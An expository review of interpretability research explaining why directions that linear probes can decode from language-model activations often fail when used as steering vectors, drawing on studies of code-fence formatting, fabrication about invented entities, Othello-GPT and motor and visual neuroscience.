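# Why directions that can be decoded from a neural network often fail to steer it

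## Reading a direction and pushing along it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out whether that activity carries information about a concept, such as whether a movie review is favorable. In activation steering, researchers add a vector to the activity while the network runs and measure how the output changes. Both techniques treat a concept as a direction in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and researchers often steer with a direction they found by probing.

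Steering takes little compute and leaves the network's weights unchanged, but its results are mixed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a vector that works on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. High probe accuracy does not guarantee that a vector will steer as intended. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports that one vector both detected and controlled a small model's output format. In the same model, another vector separated invented entities from real ones without error, but adding it made the model fabricate more.

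### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises that list in a series of stages called layers. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation, written h. Gemma 2-2B-it, the small model that Galeone and colleagues used, has 26 layers, and each activation has 2304 numbers. A ten-token prompt therefore produces 260 activations, and a researcher has to choose which to probe or push.

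Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running total as a communication channel, the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and only forward: a position can draw on itself and on earlier tokens, never on later ones. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each position separately. "Reading" from the stream means multiplying the activation by a matrix, and "writing" means adding the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the outcome as a sum, which in words is:

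activation at layer ℓ = token embedding + everything that attention and MLP parts have added up to layer ℓ

The residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding (the list of numbers with which the token started) and the outputs of the layers so far. Whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer subtracts it, so an activation can contain a good deal that no later layer uses. Steering is easy to carry out because a vector from outside can be added to the sum in the same way as a layer's output.

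After the last layer, an output matrix converts the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activation at a middle layer to see which tokens already score highest. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the logit lens at layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at the token "Tower". The paper warns against treating this ranking as a prediction of the model's output, because later layers may overwrite the top token and information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

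### Tools for reading

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe to show what each layer contributes. To build one, a researcher collects texts with and without a concept, records the activation h at a chosen layer and token, and fits a weight vector w so that the score w · h is high for the first group and low for the second. Suppose a network's activations had only two numbers. The first averaged 2 for favorable reviews and 0 for unfavorable ones, and the second was unrelated to sentiment. The vector w = (1, 0) would then be a probe for sentiment. A concept is decodable if the probe also works on examples it wasn't trained on.

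Researchers usually measure how well a direction detects a concept by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), a direction meant to tell a small model's correct answers from its wrong ones has an AUROC of 0.693, so a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one about seven times in ten.

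A researcher can also skip the classifier and take the difference of means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In the two-number network, this difference is (2, 0), which points the same way as the probe. In real networks the two vectors usually differ because a classifier, unlike the difference of means, accounts for how widely activations vary within each group.

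### Tools for changing

Steering replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength of the push. Someone who wants more cheerful text might take the difference of means between favorable and unfavorable reviews as v and add it at one layer while the model writes. A given α means little by itself, since networks work on very different scales. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report that the average variance of an activation's numbers among texts of the same kind is about 0.01 in one Llama model and between 4000 and 7000 in a Gemma model. In their own steering experiments they multiply each push by the length of h, which sets its size relative to the activation it changes.

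Erasure takes information out. In its simplest form it subtracts from h the part that lies along the probe's direction:

h̃ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

With w = (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The old probe now gives every text the same score. A new probe may still detect the concept along another direction, so erasure methods often fit a new probe and remove its direction several times. If the model's behavior then changes, the information probably mattered, though an imprecise erasure can also damage other concepts. If the behavior doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues caution that the network may never have used the information, or may have gotten the same information by another route.

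Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different input. Lincroft and colleagues run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and on "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". They then rerun the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel run. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", replacing that one activation was enough to change the answer. Researchers can also patch only the part of an activation that lies along a probe's direction, which tests that direction with values the network itself produced.

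### Two formulas

How well a vector reads a concept depends on how activations are spread out with and without it. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of the two groups, and let Σ be the covariance matrix that describes how activations vary within a group. A standard measure of the gap between the two sets of scores is then

separation = w · (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(wᵀΣw)

The numerator is the distance between the two groups' average scores, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the scores within a group. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a larger separation always means a higher AUROC. If the first number in the two-number network has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, the separation is 2 / 0.5 = 4, and the AUROC is about 0.998.

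This formula does not depend on the layers after the probe. Earlier layers produced the activations, and the researcher chose and labeled the texts. Replacing all the later layers with random ones would not change the probe's score on the same stored activations.

A push depends on precisely those later layers. Let y be some number that describes the output, such as the score of "wonderful" minus the score of "terrible" as the next token. The gradient of y, written g, lists how fast y changes as each number in h changes. For a small push,

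change in y ≈ α (v · g)

The Jacobian J collects these gradients, with one row for each output, so αJv approximates the change in all the token scores. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) starts from this form. Each gradient depends on all the layers between the push and the output, and because those layers are nonlinear, it differs from one text to the next.

In the two-number network, using the probe's own direction as the steering vector gives v = (1, 0). The probe's AUROC is 0.998 in all three of the following cases, but a small push along v affects y differently in each. If y depends only on the second number, g is (0, 1), v · g is zero, and the push has no effect. If g is (−0.5, 1), the push lowers y, so a vector that marks favorable reviews makes the text less favorable. If g is (1, 0), the push raises y, as intended.

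*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) was an early paper that separated finding a direction from measuring the network's response to it. The researchers first trained linear classifiers on the activations of image networks to find a direction for a concept such as "striped". They then took the dot product of that direction with the gradient of a class score to measure, for example, how sensitive the "zebra" score was to stripes.

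The two quantities are related, because the same training shapes the layers that write to the stream and the layers that read from it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed two language models through training and compared the directions that probes found with the directions to which the model's prediction error was most sensitive. For most of their twelve linguistic concepts, the overlap was larger than for control probes trained on random labels. But probe performance usually kept rising during training, while the overlap often peaked and then fell, or peaked more than once. These results give good reason to expect a decodable direction to have more effect than a random one, but little reason to expect that effect to be the intended one.

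*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) treats the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept and the claim that adding a vector can change it as separate hypotheses. A known result unites them under a specially chosen way of measuring angles between vectors, but the proof covers only the last layer, after which just the output matrix remains. Most steering takes place in the middle of the network, where the proof does not apply.

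### From "decodable" to "steerable"

Shafran and Geva state the assumption behind much steering work: once researchers have located a structure in the activations, intervening on it should reliably produce the intended change. They add that this assumption often fails in practice. Getting from "a probe can read the concept here" to "adding the probe's vector here will control it" requires at least seven premises.

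1. **The network uses the variable at this site.** A probe cannot establish this, as Belinkov pointed out in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). The researcher trains the probe separately, after the network has finished learning, and its accuracy says nothing about whether the concept plays any part in the network's own predictions.

2. **The vector that reads the variable is the vector to add.** A probe may owe part of its accuracy to activity that merely goes along with the concept. The network can depend on the concept and still carry it along a different direction.

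3. **Later layers respond to that vector.** Activity can move along some directions without changing what later layers read from it. These directions make up the null space of the readout, and a vector that lies mostly inside it has little effect at any moderate strength.

4. **No other copy of the variable outvotes or restores it.** Attention may already have carried the same information to other token positions, and a later layer may work it out again from the rest of the prompt.

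5. **The response stays in proportion to α and keeps its sign.** The gradient describes very small pushes, while practical ones are often large. Lee and colleagues cite work showing that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A straight push from Monday toward Tuesday, continued far enough, leaves the circle altogether.

6. **The layer and token are ones from which the network has still to read the variable.** A push on the token "Eiffel" after the last attention step cannot change the word at the end of the prompt, because nothing remains to carry it there. The form of the information at that layer matters too. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), difference-of-means steering fails at layers where the concept is present only in a nonlinear form.

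7. **The push survives rescaling.** Transformers normalize an activation to a standard size before a layer reads it. A push that mainly makes the activation longer can largely disappear at that step, and a very large one shrinks everything else in the activation relative to itself.

Any one of these can fail while the other six hold. Suppose a network uses sentiment, represents it along exactly the probe's direction and responds strongly to changes in it. Pushing along that direction could still have no effect if the push comes one layer after attention has copied the sentiment elsewhere. Or the network might not use the variable, and adding the vector could still change later layers' activations and alter the output in a way unrelated to the concept.

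A value of v · g near zero does not show which premise is false. The network may not use the variable, v may be the wrong vector for a variable the network does use, or one later layer may cancel what another passes on. Steering can also fail when v · g is large, because the product only predicts the effect of small pushes, and a push large enough to change the model's output may be well outside the range where the formula holds.

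## Where readable directions steer and where they do not

Galeone and colleagues make an unusually direct comparison by applying the same tools to two behaviors of one small model: how it formats its output and how it answers questions about things that don't exist.

### One model, two outcomes

When a user asks for JSON, a common data format, Gemma 2-2B-it wraps the data in a code fence, which is written as three backticks. To remove the fence, Galeone and colleagues built a vector from the model's output matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token. Adding a token's row to the last activation raises that token's score. They subtracted the row for the backticks from the row for the opening brace, which starts clean JSON, and added the result at layers 20 to 25.

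With a steering vector added to its activations, the model fenced every answer to 32 arithmetic questions at strengths below 2.5 and none above 3.5. The answers stayed correct, and the added vector was only 0.6% of the activation's length. None of 100 random vectors of the same length had any effect. The steering vector also separated activations that led to fenced output from those that led to unfenced output.

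For the other behavior, the researchers wrote 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matching questions about real things. The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000 on questions it was not trained on.

The difference of means also separated the groups without error, but adding it made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. The researchers then tried a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many rarely active parts. The feature responded to 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, yet amplifying it up to fiftyfold produced no extra refusals. Switching off the 500 neurons that best distinguished the groups changed nothing either.

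Vectors from the output matrix did better. The researchers built a refusal direction from tokens that open a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", minus tokens that open an answer, such as "Yes". They built a second detection direction the same way, from cautious openers such as "Unfortunately" minus confident ones such as "Paris". The two vectors were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.12 (about 83 degrees). In three other models, the cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20.

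### The cosine as a predictor

Despite these numbers, Galeone and colleagues rejected using a wide angle between the detecting and controlling vectors to predict that steering will fail. For format, the match looks perfect only because the same vector was used for both roles. When they computed the difference between the mean fenced and unfenced activations, it was nearly at right angles to the vector that steered format successfully.

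There is also no single detection direction whose angle could be measured. The difference of means and the hand-picked detection direction both separated invented from real entities almost perfectly, yet the cosine between them was 0.11. Models with similar cosines also behaved differently. Gemma usually fabricated, a Qwen model refused about 40% of the time, and a Llama model with a cosine of 0.20 refused every question about an invented entity.

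The researchers instead point to whether the vector that steers the model also works as a detector. The format vector did, but the refusal direction separated invented from real entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. This comparison cannot replace a steering experiment, because finding the vector that steers already requires one.

They still treat 0.12 as a small but real signal, since two random directions in 2304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A simpler explanation is that the token lists overlap. Both vectors add the row for "I" and subtract the row for "The", while "It" counts positively in one and negatively in the other. If all the rows were equally long and otherwise unrelated, these three tokens alone would give a cosine of about 0.11. The researchers used the same lists for every model, which may also be why the values are so similar across models.

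Control also failed less completely than the paper's title, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, suggests. The hand-picked detection direction cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40%, with no refusals on the 50 real questions. In a smaller trial with 20 invented entities, it raised the number of refusals from 12 to 17. Rotating it 15 degrees toward the refusal direction produced 18.

On a harder set of new questions, the rotated vector raised refusals from 40% to 73% for 30 obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for 30 plausible ones. It caused one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. The researchers did not test the unrotated detection direction on this set, so the rotation may not be the reason for the improvement. The strongest evidence of a failure to steer is for the difference of means, and it comes from one small model and one kind of question.

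### Errors that steering did not correct

Code fences and refusals depend largely on the first few tokens of a response. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct errors in longer reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times. Liu labeled a wrong answer "overthinking" if it was long and at least six of the ten attempts at the same question were right. These errors look like good targets for steering, because the model usually gets these questions right.

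A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. The paper's abstract calls the 71.6% figure balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, but the detailed results list balanced accuracy as 62.3%. Although the signal was statistically reliable, it was weak, and the probe detected only 34% of the overthinking cases. Another probe, which separated overthinking from correct answers, reached 81.5%.

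Liu then tried 29 ways of steering on 1,273 test questions. They included probe weights, differences of means, steering at several layers at once, and combinations of up to five directions. None raised accuracy reliably. The largest gain was 1.8 percentage points, which is within the range of chance, and several versions clearly lowered accuracy. The vector from the 81.5% probe raised accuracy by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points at one strength and lowered it by 3.8 points at twice that strength. In a second model, nine more attempts changed accuracy by less than one point.

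Steering was strong enough to change between 38% and 56% of the answers in the conditions that Liu reran to check, but it made at least as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. The tests could still have missed a small benefit, since the 95% confidence interval for one of the main tests ran from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 2.4. Liu argues that 29 results without a gain are far more decisive than one. But the 29 versions share a model, a set of questions and many closely related vectors, so they amount to fewer than 29 independent trials.

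Liu's explanation is entanglement, meaning that the overthinking direction overlaps with activity the model needs to answer correctly. By Liu's measure, about 88% of the overthinking vector lies along a direction it shares with the vectors for other kinds of error. Adding that shared direction on every question cut accuracy by 12.1 points. Erasing the overthinking direction at layer 16 cut accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing ten random directions, on a subset of 300 questions, raised it by an average of 0.3 points.

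Random directions are a weak control because one random direction among 4096 dimensions usually carries very little of the variation in the activations, so erasing it should do little harm. Directions that carry as much variation as the overthinking vector would make a fairer control. Liu also concedes that another interpretation fits the data equally well, in which the direction is itself part of correct reasoning. Under either interpretation, the model depends on activity along this direction, so disuse is a poor explanation for why steering fails.

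Timing may matter too. Liu's main vectors came from the last token of a finished answer, after any mistake had been made. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, a probe for overthinking had a balanced accuracy of only 54.4%, where chance is 50%. Vectors from that earlier position did not help either.

Liu checked that the steering code worked by using it to make the same model refuse borderline requests. Refusals rose from 4 to 9 out of 50, so the code had an effect, though a modest one on a much easier task. Some of the signal may also be usable through nonlinear edits. A small network trained to edit each activation nonlinearly raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct ones wrong.

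Liu cites similar gaps in other work, including AxBench, a benchmark on which simple prompting beat the steering methods, and a study of clinical triage.

### A game board that researchers can read and rewrite

The most thorough success in steering comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). It learned to continue lists of Othello moves with legal ones. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. The training data contained the moves but not the board. Nonlinear probes could still read the state of the board from the network's activations, though linear probes did poorly. Editing those activations changed the moves it predicted.

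*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the problem was the probes' labels. Earlier probes had classified each square as black, white or empty. Classifying squares as mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move, raised the best accuracy of a linear probe from about 75% to 99.6%.

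*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecks these results and reports similar figures, 74.5% and 98.6%. It also shows that the lower figure means little, because a predictor that knows where the players have placed discs, but works out no flips, can account for it. An unsuitable label can therefore make a variable look barely decodable even when the network represents it linearly and almost perfectly.

The same directions also steered the network. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square at each layer. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and wrong moves as errors. Over 1,000 test cases, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. When they removed a disc by adding the "empty" direction, errors fell from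 2.73 to 0.02. The more complex nonlinear edits from the original work left 0.12 and 0.11 errors, respectively.

Several conditions favored steering here. The legal moves depend on the whole board, so training rewarded the network for computing the board and using it. The researchers had found labels that matched how the network represented the board. They also edited many layers, and when they edited too few, the predictions didn't change enough. They suggest that later layers may still draw on unedited information from earlier ones, or that the network undoes the edits. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) similarly notes that one layer may be enough for reading the board, while control may require edits at several. Even so, editing a single layer had some effect in the original experiments.

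*MetaOthello* (2026) repeated these edits in networks trained on more than one version of the game. In a variant, editing the network's board representation with the probe for classic Othello worked nearly as well as using the variant's own probe, although the cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was only moderate. This is further evidence against judging a steering vector by its angle, since vectors far from parallel can have almost the same effect.

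The result has limits even within Othello. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite earlier work on a version of the network trained on real championship games instead of random legal ones. That network may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another, even when both lead to the same board. Cao and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognize illegal moves and the type of rule each one breaks. They have not yet tested whether steering along those directions makes the network break the rules.

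### Separation as a sign of steerability

Othello-GPT and the medical model differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate what makes steering work. Braun held the model and the method fixed and varied the behavior, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about attitudes and personality. In each question, one answer matches a behavior, such as preferring ten dollars now to a hundred next week, and the other doesn't. Braun appended each answer to the question and recorded the activation of Llama 2-7B-Chat at the answer token in layer 13. The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for matching and non-matching answers. Steering succeeded if it raised the score of the matching answer relative to the other on new questions.

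Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) reported in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering moved samples the intended way on average, but about a third of all samples moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. In the most steerable datasets, the differences between paired training activations pointed in similar directions, and the two groups of activations hardly overlapped along the difference of means. The least steerable datasets had scattered differences and heavy overlap.

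Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (total variance in group 1 + total variance in group 0)

They defined steerability as how steeply the preference for the matching answer rises with α. Steerability had a correlation of 0.76 with the ratio over all the models, and 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets or between layers. This study and Braun's are both correlational and used only multiple-choice questions.

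Some of the correlation may reflect the size of the push. The researchers did not scale their vectors to a common length, so a wider gap between the means also produced a larger push at the same α. They tested the ratio's numerator alone on the personality datasets. In the four Qwen and Gemma models, it predicted steerability fairly well, with correlations from 0.60 to 0.72. But length alone cannot explain the pattern, because in the two Llama models the numerator's correlations were −0.03 and 0.12, while the full ratio's were 0.70 and 0.65.

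To find out what the ratio measures, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from known feature directions. The higher the ratio, the more closely the difference of means tended to match the true feature direction (rank correlation 0.91). A low ratio may therefore mean that the vector contains much besides the intended concept. The artificial data had no later layers, so this experiment could not test how a network responds to a well-recovered direction.

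### Why separation is stricter than decodability

Separation along the difference of means demands more than success by some probe. When a researcher trains a classifier, training can choose any w that makes the separation formula large. Using the difference of means fixes w at μ₁ − μ₀. The separation along it can equal that of the best linear probe but never exceed it:

‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / √((μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ(μ₁ − μ₀)) ≤ √((μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀))

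The left side is the separation along the difference of means, and the right side is the largest separation any linear probe can achieve. A different two-number network shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that favorable reviews raise the first number by 1 and leave the second unchanged, and that both numbers contain the same noise, unrelated to whether the review is favorable, with a standard deviation of 2. The second number also has its own noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference of means is (1, 0), and its separation is 1/2, for an AUROC of about 0.64. A probe with w = (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the shared noise. Its separation is 1/0.2 = 5, for an AUROC above 0.999.

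Braun found a pattern like this in an example from the less steerable datasets, where the groups overlapped along the difference of means but trained classifiers separated them completely. The separation is weak evidence because Braun scored the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them, and in 4096 dimensions some linear boundary can split almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels. The overlap is stronger evidence, since fitting a direction to the same data would tend to hide it.

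Results from Bhattarai and Alhanai support this. The two also tested manifold capacity, which measures how few random dimensions a linear boundary needs to separate the groups. This is closer to a test of whether some probe would work, and in every model its correlation with steerability was lower than that of the signal-to-noise ratio.

The medical study fits this account. Liu reports that variation within the groups was two to four times the distance between their means. A probe could still separate overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy, but the difference of means was a poor candidate for steering.

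The result for invented entities fits this pattern less well, because the difference of means separated the groups almost perfectly and still steered the model the wrong way. The likely reason is what the groups contained. Braun, like Bhattarai and Alhanai, compared two answers to the same question, so their vectors captured the difference between doing the behavior and not doing it. Galeone and colleagues compared questions about invented things with questions about real ones, whether or not the model refused to answer, so their vector marks a type of question. Gemma 2-2B-it fabricates answers to most questions about invented things, so there is no reason to expect that making an activation more typical of those questions would produce a refusal.

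## What a neural population encodes and what downstream circuits read

Neuroscientists face the same gap between decoding and control. They can often tell from a group of neurons what an animal sees or is about to do, even when the animal's behavior hardly depends on those neurons. To describe such cases, they distinguish encoding, a statistical relation between a variable and neural activity, from readout, the function that later brain areas compute from that activity.

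### Two neurons and a muscle

Suppose that two neurons drive a muscle, and that the muscle's force follows the sum of their firing rates:

m = r₁ + r₂

At rest each neuron fires 10 times per second, so the sum is 20. The rates change to 14 and 6 when the animal plans a reach to the left, and to 6 and 14 when it plans a reach to the right. The sum remains 20 for both plans, and the muscle stays still. But the difference r₁ − r₂ is 8 for the left plan and −8 for the right, so anyone recording both neurons can tell the plans apart without error.

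A linear probe for the plan would have the weights w = (1, −1), while the muscle's force depends on the firing rates through the weights (1, 1). The dot product of the two is zero, so adding α(1, −1) to the rates leaves the force unchanged for any α up to 10. Beyond that, the second neuron's rate stays at zero because it can't be negative, while the first neuron's rate keeps rising. The muscle then contracts, but for a reason unrelated to the plan.

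With more neurons and muscles, the readout becomes a matrix W, so m = Wr. The null space of W contains every direction n for which Wn = 0. Neuroscientists call the directions at right angles to the null space output-potent. If 100 neurons drive three independent muscle signals, 97 dimensions are null, and a random direction has, on average, 3% of its squared length in the three output-potent dimensions.

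### Preparing a movement without making it

Kaufman and colleagues proposed in 2014 that motor cortex uses its null space when an animal prepares to move. They recorded from the primary motor and dorsal premotor cortex of monkeys that made straight and curved reaches. Each monkey saw the target first and had to hold still until a go signal. During this delay, neural activity already varied with the direction of the coming reach, according to Lebedev's 2017 commentary on the study, *Cortical activity in the null space*. The muscles showed no response, even though both areas project to the spinal cord.

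The null-space account predicts that the changes in neurons' firing rates during the delay cancel in the readout. In the two-neuron example, where rates of 20 and 20 cause a movement, the rates during the delay might be 14 and 6. The usual explanation had been that delay activity is a weaker version of the activity that produces the movement and stays below the threshold for moving, which would predict rates such as 12 and 12. Kaufman and colleagues estimated how cortical activity maps onto muscle activity and found that the changes during preparation largely canceled in that readout. They saw signs of the same cancellation between premotor and primary motor cortex, which would explain how one area can prepare a movement without passing the command on.

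Lebedev objected that the model appears to contradict some earlier results. The mechanism also doesn't seem to hold everywhere in the motor system. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied the part of the monkey's frontal eye fields that helps the eyes follow a moving object. They found that changes in firing rate during preparation predicted the coming movement, and they count this as evidence against the null-space hypothesis for this area.

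They propose instead that the area sets a gain, a factor that multiplies the eyes' response to visual motion. When nothing moves, the gain multiplies zero, so the eyes stay still however high the gain is. A researcher who changed this activity while the scene was still might conclude that no downstream circuit reads it, even though the same change during motion would alter the eye movement.

Activity in the null space has no effect on a particular readout at a particular time, but it can affect later output. *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), a review of work on the motor cortex, describes output-null factors as patterns that do not drive the muscles directly but are essential to the overall computation. Neurons in the cortex feed back on one another, so a pattern that has no effect on the muscles now can determine the pattern that drives them a moment later.

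### What one visual area reads from another

Most brain areas send their output to other areas instead of to muscles, which makes the readout harder to observe. Semedo and colleagues (2019) estimated it for two visual areas in monkeys, V1 (the first stage of vision in the cortex) and V2 (which receives much of V1's output). *Inter-area communication in the brain* (Semedo, 2018) gives the details.

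The researchers showed drifting stripes to three anesthetized monkeys while recording from neurons in V1 and V2. They repeated each of eight orientations 400 times. Neurons respond somewhat differently each time the same image appears, and the researchers analyzed only these fluctuations. They tested which fluctuations in V1 predicted fluctuations in V2 during the same tenth of a second. For comparison, they held out some V1 neurons, similar to the V2 neurons in number and firing rate, and predicted their activity from the other recorded V1 neurons.

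Their method was reduced-rank regression, which *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) calls the most popular way to estimate such a channel. If X holds the activity of the V1 neurons and Y the activity of the target neurons, the method fits

Y ≈ XB, with the rank of B at most r

Each column of B holds the weights that predict one target neuron. In ordinary regression, these columns can point in as many directions as there are target neurons. Limiting the rank forces every column to be a combination of r directions in V1's activity. The researcher raises r until the predictions stop improving. Semedo and colleagues named the space spanned by the resulting directions the communication subspace. V1 activity at right angles to it is "private" because it predicts nothing in the target.

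V1 activity predicted the two groups about equally well, accounting for 15.2% of the variability in V2 and 12.9% in the held-out V1 neurons. But predicting V2 took only 2.2 dimensions of V1 activity on average, compared with 3.5 for the held-out V1 neurons. This was true even though V2's own activity had more dimensions by a separate measure, 5.0 compared with 3.7. The largest fluctuations in V1 were not the ones that best predicted V2, so a researcher who looked for the dominant pattern in V1 could easily pick one to which V2 hardly responds.

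The channel depends on how the connections are weighted, not on which V1 neurons connect to V2. Byron Yu, who co-led the study, suggests in the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019) that each downstream area may have its own communication subspace. V1 could then send color to one area and motion to another, even though the same neurons carry both. Activity along a direction that is private with respect to V2 might be the main input to a different area.

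The exact dimension counts deserve little weight because they depend on the amount of data. When Semedo used only 100 of the 400 repetitions, the method found about one dimension for each target, and the gap between the V1 and V2 counts widened as the data increased. The finding that the channel between areas is low-dimensional has more support. Semedo found such a channel again with naturalistic images, and between V1 and another visual area, V4, in awake monkeys. A circuit model in *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* also produces a low-dimensional channel between V1 and V2 and a higher-dimensional one within V1.

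Prediction doesn't establish that V1 causes the activity in V2, because a third area could drive both. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, tested causation in mice by briefly silencing either V1 or a higher visual area, LM, while recording from the other. Each area did influence the other, but the neurons it affected changed within a tenth of a second. LM's influence on V1 changed even faster when the mouse saw an image that predicted a reward. A communication subspace estimated from a whole recording may therefore average over several brief readouts.

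### Decision signals that decisions barely needed

The clearest case of a decodable signal with little effect on behavior comes from Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*. They trained two monkeys to judge which way a visual pattern was moving and answer by looking at one of two targets. They compared two areas of the cortex, the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). Firing rates in LIP ramp up or down while the animal watches, with a slope that depends on the strength of the motion, as if the neurons were adding up the evidence.

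The researchers used choice probability to measure how closely a neuron's activity followed the animal's decision. Choice probability is an AUROC for the animal's choice, calculated so that differences in the stimulus cannot contribute. It averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so ranking the areas by how well they reveal the decision would put LIP first.

The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into one area at a time. With MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion fell by 68.5% over six sessions. It recovered when the researchers moved the pattern to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not cover. With LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which could be due to chance. The monkeys also did not start to favor one target, and they gave early and late evidence the same weight as before.

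Electrodes next to the injection site confirmed in every session that the drug had silenced the neurons. In a second task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered locations, silencing LIP made them choose the side of the visual field opposite the injection about 9% less often and made their eye movements to that side less accurate. So LIP did influence behavior, but it had little effect on the decision that could be decoded so well from its activity.

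Katz and colleagues checked whether another part of the brain had taken over from LIP. They found no signs of recovery within or across sessions. They also ran six sessions with both targets on the same side, where the LIP of the other hemisphere should be of little help, and again saw no clear deficit. These controls make some forms of compensation unlikely, but the researchers accept that other areas may process the same evidence in parallel, which would make LIP dispensable in this task.

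The tests of the two areas also differed somewhat. In the MT sessions, the moving pattern appeared in the silenced neurons' part of the visual field, while in the main LIP sessions, one of the answer targets did. Katz and colleagues suggest that putting the pattern in the LIP neurons' part of the visual field could reveal a larger role for LIP. An earlier experiment had changed monkeys' decisions by stimulating LIP electrically, but Katz and colleagues point out that such currents also activate connected areas.

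The experiment shows that LIP was not necessary for this decision under these conditions. It does not establish whether downstream circuits ignore the signal in LIP or whether another area carries a copy that can support the decision. In either case, being able to decode the decision from LIP does not imply that changing LIP activity would control it, and the choice probabilities did not reveal either possibility.

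### Finer information than behavior shows

Decoding can also reveal much more detail than an animal's behavior does. In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice viewing tilted patterns. The responses of single neurons were unreliable indicators of the angle. But a weighted sum of thousands of neurons' responses, with weights fitted by linear regression, distinguished 45 degrees from 46 degrees on 95% of held-out trials. The smallest difference it could reliably detect was 0.35 degrees in V1 and 0.37 degrees in higher visual areas.

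Mice trained by another laboratory to report such differences needed about 29 degrees, roughly 80 times as much. Neither the choice of images nor the animals' arousal could explain the gap. In a separate task, variation in V1 did not explain variation in the animals' responses, and activity related to behavior arose in areas outside the sensory cortex. Stringer and colleagues conclude that the signal in visual cortex is precise enough and that downstream decoders limit what the mouse can report.

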